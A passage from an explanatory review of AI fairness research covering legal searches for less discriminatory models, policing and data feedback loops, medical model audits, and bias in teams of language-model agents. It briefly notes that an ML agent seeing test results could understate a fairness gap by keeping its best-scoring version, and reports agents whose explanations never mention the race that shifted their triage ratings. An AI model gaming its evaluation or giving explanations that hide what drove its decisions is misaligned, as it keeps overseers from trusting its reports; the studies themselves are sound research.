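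Black and colleagues want companies to make a reasonable search for such alternatives as part of the second step. They argue that a model can hardly be necessary if the company could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Developers already train and compare many models to improve accuracy, so recording each model's disparity would add little work. The people suing usually lack the data, money and expertise to search for alternatives themselves.

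Older law also gives the argument some support. In the early 1970s, several federal courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative with less racial impact existed. A 1975 Supreme Court decision described it as the worker's job to prove that such an alternative existed, but federal guidelines in 1978 again made employers responsible for a reasonable search for alternatives.

Black and colleagues accept that a search won't always find much. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, so there are few to redistribute between groups. Developers can't know in advance which changes will help, and some searches may cost more than a company can afford. But the search doesn't have to be exhaustive. An independent monitor of the online lender Upstart searched for alternatives by trying different subsets of the model's input features and tuning hyperparameters, without revisiting the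 rest of the development process.

Laufer and colleagues examine whether a company could object that no fairer model exists. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 60 people in the first and 40 in the second would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Closing that gap takes 20 mistakes, such as rejecting 20 people in the first group who would repay, and lowers accuracy to 90%. A company whose model is at most 90% accurate could therefore replace it with decisions that are at least as accurate and have no gap.

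Their general proof scores a model by its true-positive rate minus λ times its false-positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. A replacement with no gap exists whenever the score is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ the higher. With λ = 1, the limit in the example is 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. Few real models come close to such a limit. However, the proof relies on already knowing who will repay. It shows that better decisions exist, but a model may not be able to learn them from the available features.

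A company also can't use the difficulty of the search to excuse missing a large improvement in fairness, though it can for a tiny one. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer alternative exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But they also prove that, with full information about the population, an efficient method can come as close to the least discriminatory model as anyone wants.

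Evaluating an alternative in court is harder, because both sides have already seen all the data. Someone could propose a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the company's old records and everyone in its new ones. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for lending. A flexible neural network can memorise data in a similar way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no test based only on past data can define a less discriminatory alternative. A court would have to judge whether the proposed model is reasonably likely to be as accurate and significantly less discriminatory in future, and treat a much more complex model with suspicion.

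The two papers differ on how to treat models that a company tested and rejected. Black and colleagues say that a rejected model with less disparity might count as evidence against the company. But in one of Laufer and colleagues' tests on census data, the random forest that looked fairest out of 100 was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. So a company that searched in good faith would usually have rejected a model that later proved fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing companies for this. They suggest judging past conduct by the data available before the model went into use, and using newer data to decide whether the company should switch models.

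### Benchmarks as a search

Researchers also search collectively by publishing many models, comparing them on shared benchmarks, and building on the ones with the highest scores. For years the main benchmark for recognising objects was ImageNet, with its large share of American pictures.

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) compared progress on standard benchmarks with results on two large crowd-sourced collections of photographs from around the world. Advances on ImageNet improved results on standard benchmarks 2.5 times as much as on the global photographs. The best models also widened the performance gaps between regions nearly threefold.

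The accuracy gap between regions can grow even when accuracy improves in every region. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% in Europe and from 55% to 65% in Africa, the gap would grow from 5 points to 15. The study doesn't prove that competition over ImageNet caused the wider gaps, since newer models also differ in size and training data. It found that more carefully chosen or more representative training data could help.

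A fairness method that survives years of comparison on the same few datasets may suit those datasets especially well. Perrone et al., Nguyen et al., Simões et al. and Laufer et al. all tested their methods on the same census income data, and three of the four also used the German credit data. Weerts et al. say they can't endorse using existing benchmarks to claim progress in fairness, because the tasks have lost their connection to real decisions about people.

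### When AI agents build the models

Given a dataset and a prediction task, an AI agent for machine-learning engineering can now run the whole search, writing the code for a pipeline, testing it, and revising it repeatedly to improve the score. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), two such agents are asked to build a classifier that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is fair across skin tones. The paper also raises the question of how users can oversee a pipeline they did not help build, especially since people tend to trust machine-generated work too much.

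Other researchers build fairness into the agent. Dai and Zhang (2025) designed FairAgent for people without specialist training. It uses a language model to check the data for possible bias, prepare them, and apply a correction that fits the user's requirements. They report better performance and much shorter development time. The user still has to decide what fairness means for the task, and Weerts and colleagues worry that automation will discourage people from thinking about that choice.

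Agents also make it easy to try far more models, so untouched test data matters more. With the 2-point measurement error in the earlier example, the model that looked fairest out of 1,000 equally fair ones would have a measured gap of 3.5 points when its true gap was 10. An agent that can see the test results while it works could understate the gap in this way without intending to deceive, by keeping whichever version scored best.

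## What happens when decisions become training data?

Many systems help produce the training data for their next version. This creates a feedback loop in which a skew in one version can affect what the next one learns.

A loop can arise because a decision determines which outcomes anyone can record. An employer, for example, finds out how well people work only if it hires them. Researchers call such data selective labels. The labels may all be accurate, but there are none for the people the system rejected. A loop can also arise when a model's outputs become training data, as when people post captions that a model wrote and a developer later collects them from the web. Some of the labels are then the model's own guesses, even if the data leaves no one out.

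Selective labels expose only some of a model's mistakes. Suppose a hiring model overrates applicants from college X and underrates those from college Y. The company hires people from X, sees some of them do badly, and the next version of the model rates X lower. It hires nobody from Y, so it never collects the data that would show the model rated them too low. Courts and lenders have the same problem, because courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them, and lenders see repayment only on the loans they make.

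### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

Policing is the best-studied case, because the crimes that officers discover depend on where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. They assume that each area should get the same share of patrols as it has of crime. Their model works like drawing balls from an urn:

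1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, the system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, so the system never detects that the crime rates are equal. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the old records list twice as many crimes in A as in B, A ends up with two thirds of the patrols on average, so the loop preserves the old skew on average but doesn't amplify it.

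The loop does amplify a real difference in crime. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. The right share of patrols for B is 11/21, or 52.4%, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the system eventually sends every patrol there. The probability that the next new record comes from A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. If the balls are evenly split, A supplies 47.6% of the new records, which is less than its 50% share of the balls. Its share therefore falls, and it gets fewer visits. When A has 20% of the balls, it supplies only 18.5% of the new records, so its share keeps falling until it reaches zero.

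The proof describes the very long run. If each area starts with 100 records and random variation averages out, B's share reaches 60% only after about 14,000 more records, which would take one officer over 350 years to collect. A larger force would collect records faster, and a system that discards old records would drift faster because each new one counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues included forgetting when they simulated two areas of Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 drug crimes in one area and 379 in the other. Estimates based on a public health survey put the true numbers at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share reached 100%. Its share also reached 100% when they paired it with a randomly chosen area, although it should have been 61%.

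They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. They retrained it every simulated day on the previous 180 days of records. PredPol did not settle at the right shares either, but its predictions varied widely from one run to the next. The urn model therefore explains why the loop goes wrong but does not predict exactly what a real program will do.

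### Why reported crime softens the loop

Residents can report crimes wherever the officer happens to be. These reports add balls of both colours every day, so neither area's share can fall to zero. Let w be the weight that the system gives to reports, with the remaining 1 − w going to crimes the officer discovers. The share of patrols sent to A, x, settles where A's share of new records also equals x:

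x = λ_A[(1 − w)x + w] / (λ_A[(1 − w)x + w] + λ_B[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w])

The terms in square brackets measure how much of each area's crime enters the system's data. With w = 1, the data cover both areas equally well, and the formula gives the right answer. With w = 0, the data include only the crime the officer finds. The table shows the long-run share of patrols that goes to the area with more crime.

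| Weight given to reports | Areas with crime rates of 10% and 11% | The two Oakland areas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 97% |
| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 100% (the right share) | 52% | 57% |

In this model, giving equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries removes most of the distortion, as long as residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen. Removing all of it would require the system to ignore what officers discover.

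### Discarding records to repair the loop

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by deleting some of the records of crimes that officers discover. If an officer visits A nine days in ten and B one day in ten, equal crime rates will produce nine times as many records in A. They therefore delete each new record from A with 90% probability and each one from B with 10% probability, which leaves the two areas with the same number of records on average. If crime is more common in one area, the remaining records reflect the difference.

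Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the system keeps them all. In the simulations, the repair brought the urn model to the right shares, and PredPol's predictions, though still noisy, fluctuated around them. The repair changes only the data that go into the program, so a police force could use it without access to the program's code.

However, with a 90:10 split and equal crime rates, the repair discards 82% of the discovered crimes. A related method from survey statistics keeps every record but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

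The repair assumes that the police discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, but officers in A search twice as many people and find twice as many crimes per visit. The repaired system would send two thirds of the patrols to A, because it can correct only for how often the police visit an area and not for what they do there.

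Crime reports from victims can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only these reports. It predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, regardless of the true crime rate. A system that relies on victims' reports to avoid the feedback loop created by patrol data could therefore neglect people who don't trust the police enough to call them.

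### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues tested whether PredPol was worse than the method it replaces, hot spots policing, which sends officers to places where recent crimes were most concentrated. They simulated PredPol and two versions of hot spots policing, one using a month of records and the other a year or more. Each simulation covered 300 days from January 2019 and used real crime records from Baltimore. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, whether the system learned from reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

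Patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month version of hot spots policing, and in three with the one-year version. Amplification was therefore common, but not specific to PredPol, the newer software.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the fairest of the three in six of the eight scenarios, with the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime. It also detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios. But it drifted faster than the others on most measures, and by the last day the one-year version of hot spots policing was the most accurate in six scenarios. A city that tested the methods for only a few weeks could choose PredPol and later find that its advantage had disappeared.

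Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it was trained on all crimes. The racial gap shrank only when patrols had started out concentrated on one group and were moving towards the other. In those cases, a longer simulation might have shown the gap reopening in the opposite direction.

Feedback may not explain all of the drift, because crime itself changed over the simulated year. A 2022 simulation that Semsar and colleagues describe isolates the effect of feedback better by placing crimes at random. Clear hotspots formed within 48 days when PredPol learned from the results of its own patrols, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

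The Baltimore study treats police records as a complete list of crimes and assumes that victims are equally likely to report them in every neighbourhood. It also ignores any effect patrols have on crime. If patrols deter crime, an area with many officers might produce fewer new records, which would weaken the loop.

### A limit on how far the skew can grow

When a model's outputs become training data, the outcome depends heavily on how much new data still comes from people. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto consider a developer who starts with photographs that people have labelled. In each round, people label m new photographs and the current model labels k more. The developer adds all of them to the collection and trains a new model on everything. Taori and Hashimoto prove that in every round

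difference between the model's skew and the original skew ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

The skew can be any measurable tendency, such as the share of people labelled as women. The original skew is the skew in the human labels. The calibration error δ is a limit on how far the skew in a model's outputs can differ, on average, from the skew in its training data.

A simple calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the loop has run for so long that nearly all the data come from these rounds, and the model's skew is off by an amount e. The model labelled a fraction k/(m + k) of the data, so the skew in the data as a whole is off by ek/(m + k). Training adds at most δ to this. The error stops growing when

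e = ek/(m + k) + δ

which gives e = δ(m + k)/m. If the model labels half of the new photographs, the final error is at most twice δ. If it labels 80%, the limit is five times δ, and at 99% it is 100 times δ.

Other researchers expect the skew to keep growing. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) proposes a toy model in which bias compounds. If each round of training increases the bias by 10%, it is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds and never levels off. This model has no steady supply of unaffected human data. Taori and Hashimoto's result also gives no limit in that case, because m is zero. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in whether people keep adding labels that the model hasn't influenced.

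The limit also holds only if the model's labels do not change what people photograph and δ does not increase as the collection grows.

### Testing the limit

Taori and Hashimoto ran this loop on three kinds of data. In the first test, half of the pictures showed dogs, nine times as many as showed any other kind of object. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled "dog" had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Overall accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold.

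The skew grew much more on imSitu, the collection that includes the cooking pictures. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities that women perform in 60 to 80% of the images. Women made up 70% of the people in these images, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, this share rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half.

Most of the increase, 20 points, came from the first model, before any feedback. The mathematical limit was uninformative here because, with δ at about 20 points, even the smaller factor of 2 allows an increase of 40 points, which would take the share of women to 110%. Predictions also shifted towards men for activities that men dominated.

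The third test used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences taken from the web. After 13 rounds in which the model wrote 80% of the new completions, text from beam search had become much more repetitive. Taori and Hashimoto measured this by counting quotation marks, which were common in repetitive passages. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted limit. They had based that limit on a δ estimated from the first model alone, and δ can be larger for later models.

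Feedback made the beam-search text less toxic. A classifier rated 23% of the original completions as toxic, compared with about 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the share was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. With beam search, the feedback loop increased the model's existing difference from the data, which in this case was its milder language.

Taori and Hashimoto also stabilised beam search by training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its training text and reproduced the variety in it. Toxicity and repetition then behaved much as they did with sampling. But the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose from 32 to 599, so the model would be of little practical use.

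### Training on generated text

Language models are trained on a growing amount of machine-written text. Research on model collapse has shown that repeated training on such text can make a model lose rare words and patterns. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) examined whether bias grows before this damage becomes obvious.

Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies by continuing the first 30 tokens of human ones, and these replaced the human biographies in the next round of training. To measure bias, the researchers gave the model other human biographies and asked it to choose the right profession from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician. They summarised the differences in accuracy between men's and women's biographies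 in a single gap score.

The model recognised nurses more reliably when they were women and professors more reliably when they were men, and the score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. Perplexity improved over the same period, from 16.1 to 10.6, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have thought the model was getting better. However, perplexity was measured on each round's training text, and a model can easily predict text like its own.

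The model did get worse on other measures. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%. The best evidence that bias grows before performance falls comes from the first round, when the gap score had already reached 15.8 but the MMLU score had barely changed.

The results were less steady when the model wrote complete biographies after seeing three examples. The gap score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. The smaller gap was not a clear improvement, because by then the MMLU score had fallen to 25%, about the same as guessing, and accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

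Proskurina and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the original model each round on text from the previous round's model. The gap score still ended at 17.9 or 18.9, depending on how the model wrote the biographies. The generated text can therefore pass on the bias even if the developer discards the model that wrote it.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found that bias can also shrink. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2b 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had it write five new ones from each. They repeated this twice with the new instructions, producing 6,250 in the last generation. One measure of bias compared the meaning of each instruction with typically male and female examples. It rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the set that started with the least bias,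 but fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in the set that started with the most.

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that bias moves towards a level specific to the model, which they put at 0.11 to 0.13. Three generations are too few to confirm this, since the most biased set was still well above that range. A second measure, a count of stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, rose in the two less biased sets and hardly changed in the most biased one.

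The two studies are compatible because Kattamuri and colleagues never retrained their model. Its tendencies stayed fixed, so the bias in its output could rise or fall towards the level they set. Retraining can change those tendencies in every round, so there is no fixed level for the bias to settle at. Both studies used small models, and developers who filter generated text or mix it with enough human writing may get different results. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, but they didn't test whether this also limits bias.

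### When people pick up a model's bias

New human data may also be influenced by the model, because people can learn from the models they use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

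The network amplified the skew because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot used accurate labels with a 3-point skew towards "sad", the trained network had the same 3-point skew. When they used random labels with the same skew, the network answered "sad" every time. This is the same effect as with the nurses and doctors.

Another 50 people then did the task, but after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Over 300 trials, the share of "sad" among their initial answers rose from 51% to 61%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied individual answers. Among people who saw other people's answers instead of the network's, the share did not change significantly. Participants changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with another person.

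A similar shift occurred with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then asked 100 people to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. The share who chose the white man was 32% before they saw the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The share did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

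Working with an accurate algorithm can also make people more accurate, as it did when they estimated the movement of dots on their own afterwards. None of the experiments trained a new model on the changed human judgements, so they show how each step could work but don't show the skew growing over repeated rounds.

People can keep repeating a biased system's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. Participants kept making the AI's mistakes after the help ended.

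*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) later tested whether a warning helps. The simulated AI always misclassified one type of tissue sample. People told nothing about its accuracy got 29% of these samples wrong while using it and 19% wrong afterwards. People who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong got 13% and 7% wrong. The difference after the AI was removed was not statistically significant in this experiment, but in a second experiment a general warning did reduce the bias people picked up. In a third, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

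Hiring decisions could carry a model's bias into its successor's training data. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the applicants were equally qualified men from four racial groups, and that simulated AI recommendations favoured some groups to varying degrees. It also reports that people showed little bias without recommendations but mirrored the AI's bias when given them. A company that trained its next model on such choices would be treating them as human judgements, even though the previous model had helped to shape them.

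### Evidence from systems in use

The evidence for complete loops in these studies comes from proofs, simulations and controlled experiments. Field evidence covers only parts of a loop. Vicente and Matute describe a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The case suggests that professionals can learn from a model they use on the job, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' decisions changed a later version of the model.

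Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial of predictive policing in Los Angeles. On some days, human analysts chose 20 areas for extra patrols, and on others an algorithm similar to PredPol chose them. The trial found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two. But the analysts' choices may have been skewed as well, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that the algorithm was fair. The trial also didn't test whether patrols became more concentrated after long use, which is what the loop would cause.

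*Data Feedback Loops* reports that researchers at Google began to watermark the company's online translations because they worried that its translation model would train on them. This was a precaution, so it doesn't show how much bias the model would gain from training on its own translations. To measure that effect in a deployed system, researchers would need data that the system doesn't influence, like the health survey behind the Oakland estimates.

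## What have audits of medical models found?

Medical records often show how ill a patient was as well as what a model predicted, so an auditor can compare the two. The best-known audit of this kind found a model that accurately predicted patients' medical costs, which were its target, rather than how ill they were.

### A programme for the sickest patients

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that scores patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. They used about 100,000 yearly scores from a large hospital system, 12% of them for Black patients and the rest for white patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How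 Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile and flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, with input from their doctors.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses.

Without using race, the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. In general they do, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care, which can keep costs low even for very ill patients.

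Black patients made up 17.7% of the people the software put forward automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer programme, replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the next candidates of each race were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the places to 46.5%. (People sometimes quote this figure as the share of Black patients who would get help, which is a different quantity.)

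A check of selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients received 12% of the scores but 17.7% of the automatic places, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Because Black patients were sicker, selection based on an accurate measure of need would have included them even more often.

To test the choice of target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same records. When a model predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients it scored in the top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The simulation's figure was much higher, at 46.5%, partly because it used patients' recorded health, which the model had to predict. The researchers also worked with the software's developer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with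 white patients with the same score, by 84%.

The software got its bias from the spending data. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software did not amplify the gap in spending. The harm came from using predicted spending to decide who needed care.

### Better predictions of the wrong target

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, a talk on the audit, Obermeyer traces the problem to the software's objective of predicting cost. Because Black patients cost less at the same level of health, an accurate prediction of cost is a biased prediction of health. Searching over more models would have made the scores predict cost more accurately without removing that bias.

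Giving a model more information can even make its scores worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with arrests as a proxy for crime, but the same can happen with medical costs. Suppose a group of patients all had the same medical bills last year, but half live near a hospital and half live two hours away. The distant patients go to hospital less readily, so they were probably sicker than the nearby patients. The invented numbers below use a scale where one point of illness normally costs $1,000.

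| | Patients who live nearby | Patients who live far away |
|---|---|---|
| True illness | 4 | 6 |
| Next year's cost, in thousands of dollars | 6 | 4 |
| Prediction from past bills | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction from past bills and address | 6 | 4 |

Adding the address makes the cost predictions perfect. But when the predictions are used to measure illness, their average squared error rises from 1 to 4. If the programme had room for half of these patients, it would now choose the healthier half.

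Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for any proxy and any extra feature. When a model that predicts the proxy as well as possible gains the feature, its squared error on the true outcome changes by

V − 2C

V is the variance that the feature adds to the predictions for people whose other features are the same. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, and it is positive if people with higher predictions have more need. In the example, V is 1 and C is −1, so the error rises by 3. The feature reduces the error only if C is more than half of V. This is always the case when the proxy differs from the true outcome by independent random error, which is why more data usually helps when the labels are merely noisy.

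A developer can't calculate C without a direct measure of need. A hospital that recorded only costs would therefore see its model improve on every test it could run, while the model got worse at finding sick patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers have to work out what causes the proxy before choosing which features to include.

Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the audit in a June 2026 podcast interview with KFF, a health policy research organisation. According to KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), the interview emphasised that the context around medical data determines whether AI is useful and fair. KFF also says that Obermeyer's research has influenced hospital AI practices worldwide.

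### When patients supply the label

A better label can make a model less biased than the doctors it might otherwise have copied. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients even when doctors grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grades miss.

In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. The standard grades doctors gave the X-rays accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain was therefore associated with features visible in the X-rays that the standard grades did not capture.

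If the network had learned from the doctors' grades, it would probably have missed what the doctors missed. It would also have explained less of the gap if its training patients had been less racially and economically diverse. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and causes outside the knee may account for some of it.

### What models see in X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-Served Patient Populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained standard networks on three large collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the networks classified sick patients as healthy. The networks made this error more often for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The error rates were higher still for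 some people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

These errors are disagreements between the networks and the reports, so they look like a bias that training added. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the test images came from the same collections as the training images. If the reports miss more disease in one group, both sets contain the same kind of mistakes, and the results can't distinguish a biased model from biased labels. The audit therefore shows a disparity but doesn't establish whether the networks inherited, amplified or created it.

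Networks can also recognise a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists can't do. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences in body mass, breast density or disease did not explain these scores, and the networks could still predict race when the researchers degraded the images.

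A model that can recognise race can use it as a shortcut even when nobody enters the patient's race, though the ability is not itself a bias. Hall and colleagues found in experiments with inverted pictures that models amplified a skew mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models that read X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. Models that stored more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. Existing corrections could reduce the gaps without much loss of accuracy when the models were tested on data similar to what they were trained on. But the model that was fairest at the original hospital was often not the fairest at a new one, where models that stored little demographic information were generally fairer.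 This suggests that the shortcuts add to the disparity, and that a hospital can't rely on fairness results from elsewhere.

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, so its faults can spread to all of them. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared a classifier built on Google's chest X-ray model with an ordinary network. They tested whether the features each model extracted from the images differed by sex and race, and found significant differences in ten of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and four for the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model were also 11 to 12% worse than average at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. These classifiers probably inherited at least some of their bias from the foundation model, so a hospital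 that uses one could end up with a biased system even if its own data isn't skewed.

Newer foundation models learn from X-rays paired with text and can be as accurate as specialists. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on five X-ray collections from around the world. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, especially in Black women. The disparity between groups was also larger for the models than for the radiologists, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was already in the models' training data.

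### Emergency cases that differ by one word

An auditor can give a language model the same medical case twice, changing only the word for the patient's race, as Pan and colleagues did with descriptions of people. If the answers differ consistently over many cases, the word must be causing the difference.

Omar and colleagues (2025) used this method on emergency cases and found that language models recommended more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked whether a team of models would correct such a bias. Many developers expect a team to average out its members' mistakes, as several doctors might by discussing a case.

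They took 120 real cases from a US emergency department and wrote versions that were identical except for the race given. Each team had five copies of one model, either Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama. The copies, called agents, first answered alone, then exchanged views over two rounds. A final step read their answers and produced the team's decision. The teams came in four designs:

- a shared pool, where every agent read all the others
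- a ring, where each agent read its two neighbours
- a chain, where each agent read only the one before it
- a hub, where one agent read the other four and passed information between them

The main outcome was triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. When the agents answered alone, changing the patient's race from white to Black changed the urgency rating by at least one level in 6 to 11% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these changes gave the Black patient a more urgent rating. The ratio of more urgent to less urgent ratings was 99 to 11 for Llama and 63 to 26 for Phi-4, which had the smallest imbalance.

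After discussion, the Black version was still rated more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and design. The gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 levels. A gap of 0.05 would result if one in 20 Black patients moved up a level. The table averages the gap over the 20 combinations.

| | Average gap in urgency, in levels |
|---|---|
| Agents answering alone | 0.044 |
| Team decision | 0.044 |
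| Team decision, final step told to be fair | 0.045 |
| Team decision, race words removed from the final step | 0.044 |
| Team decision, every agent told to correct its own bias | 0.071 |

Wang, Wang and Yang stress that every model had at least one design that amplified its bias. But discussion widened the gap in 12 combinations of model and design, narrowed it in seven and left it the same in one, and the average gap did not change. Some of the variation between designs is chance. Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four designs before any discussion, when the design could not have affected it. The results are good evidence that teams inherit their members' bias, but much weaker evidence that particular designs amplify it.

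Removing race words from the final step failed because race had already affected the numbers used in that step. The agents could see the patient's race when they chose urgency levels, tests and admissions, and they passed those choices on. Removing race from the text that every agent reads closes the gap, because the two versions are then identical, and it barely changed accuracy in these tests. Real records are harder to clean because they contain other clues to a patient's race. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a 2026 study in which the bias remained after an attempt to remove such clues.

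Telling each agent to recognise and correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving each agent a different version of the patient reduced disagreement in the shared pool, where the gap between agents that saw a Black patient and those that saw a white one shrank by 67 to 94% after discussion. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, that gap grew in three of the five models.

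In a separate run, Qwen3 and Mistral agents had to explain their answers. The Black and white versions received different urgency levels in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations for those cases mentioned race. A doctor reading one patient's explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race had made a difference.

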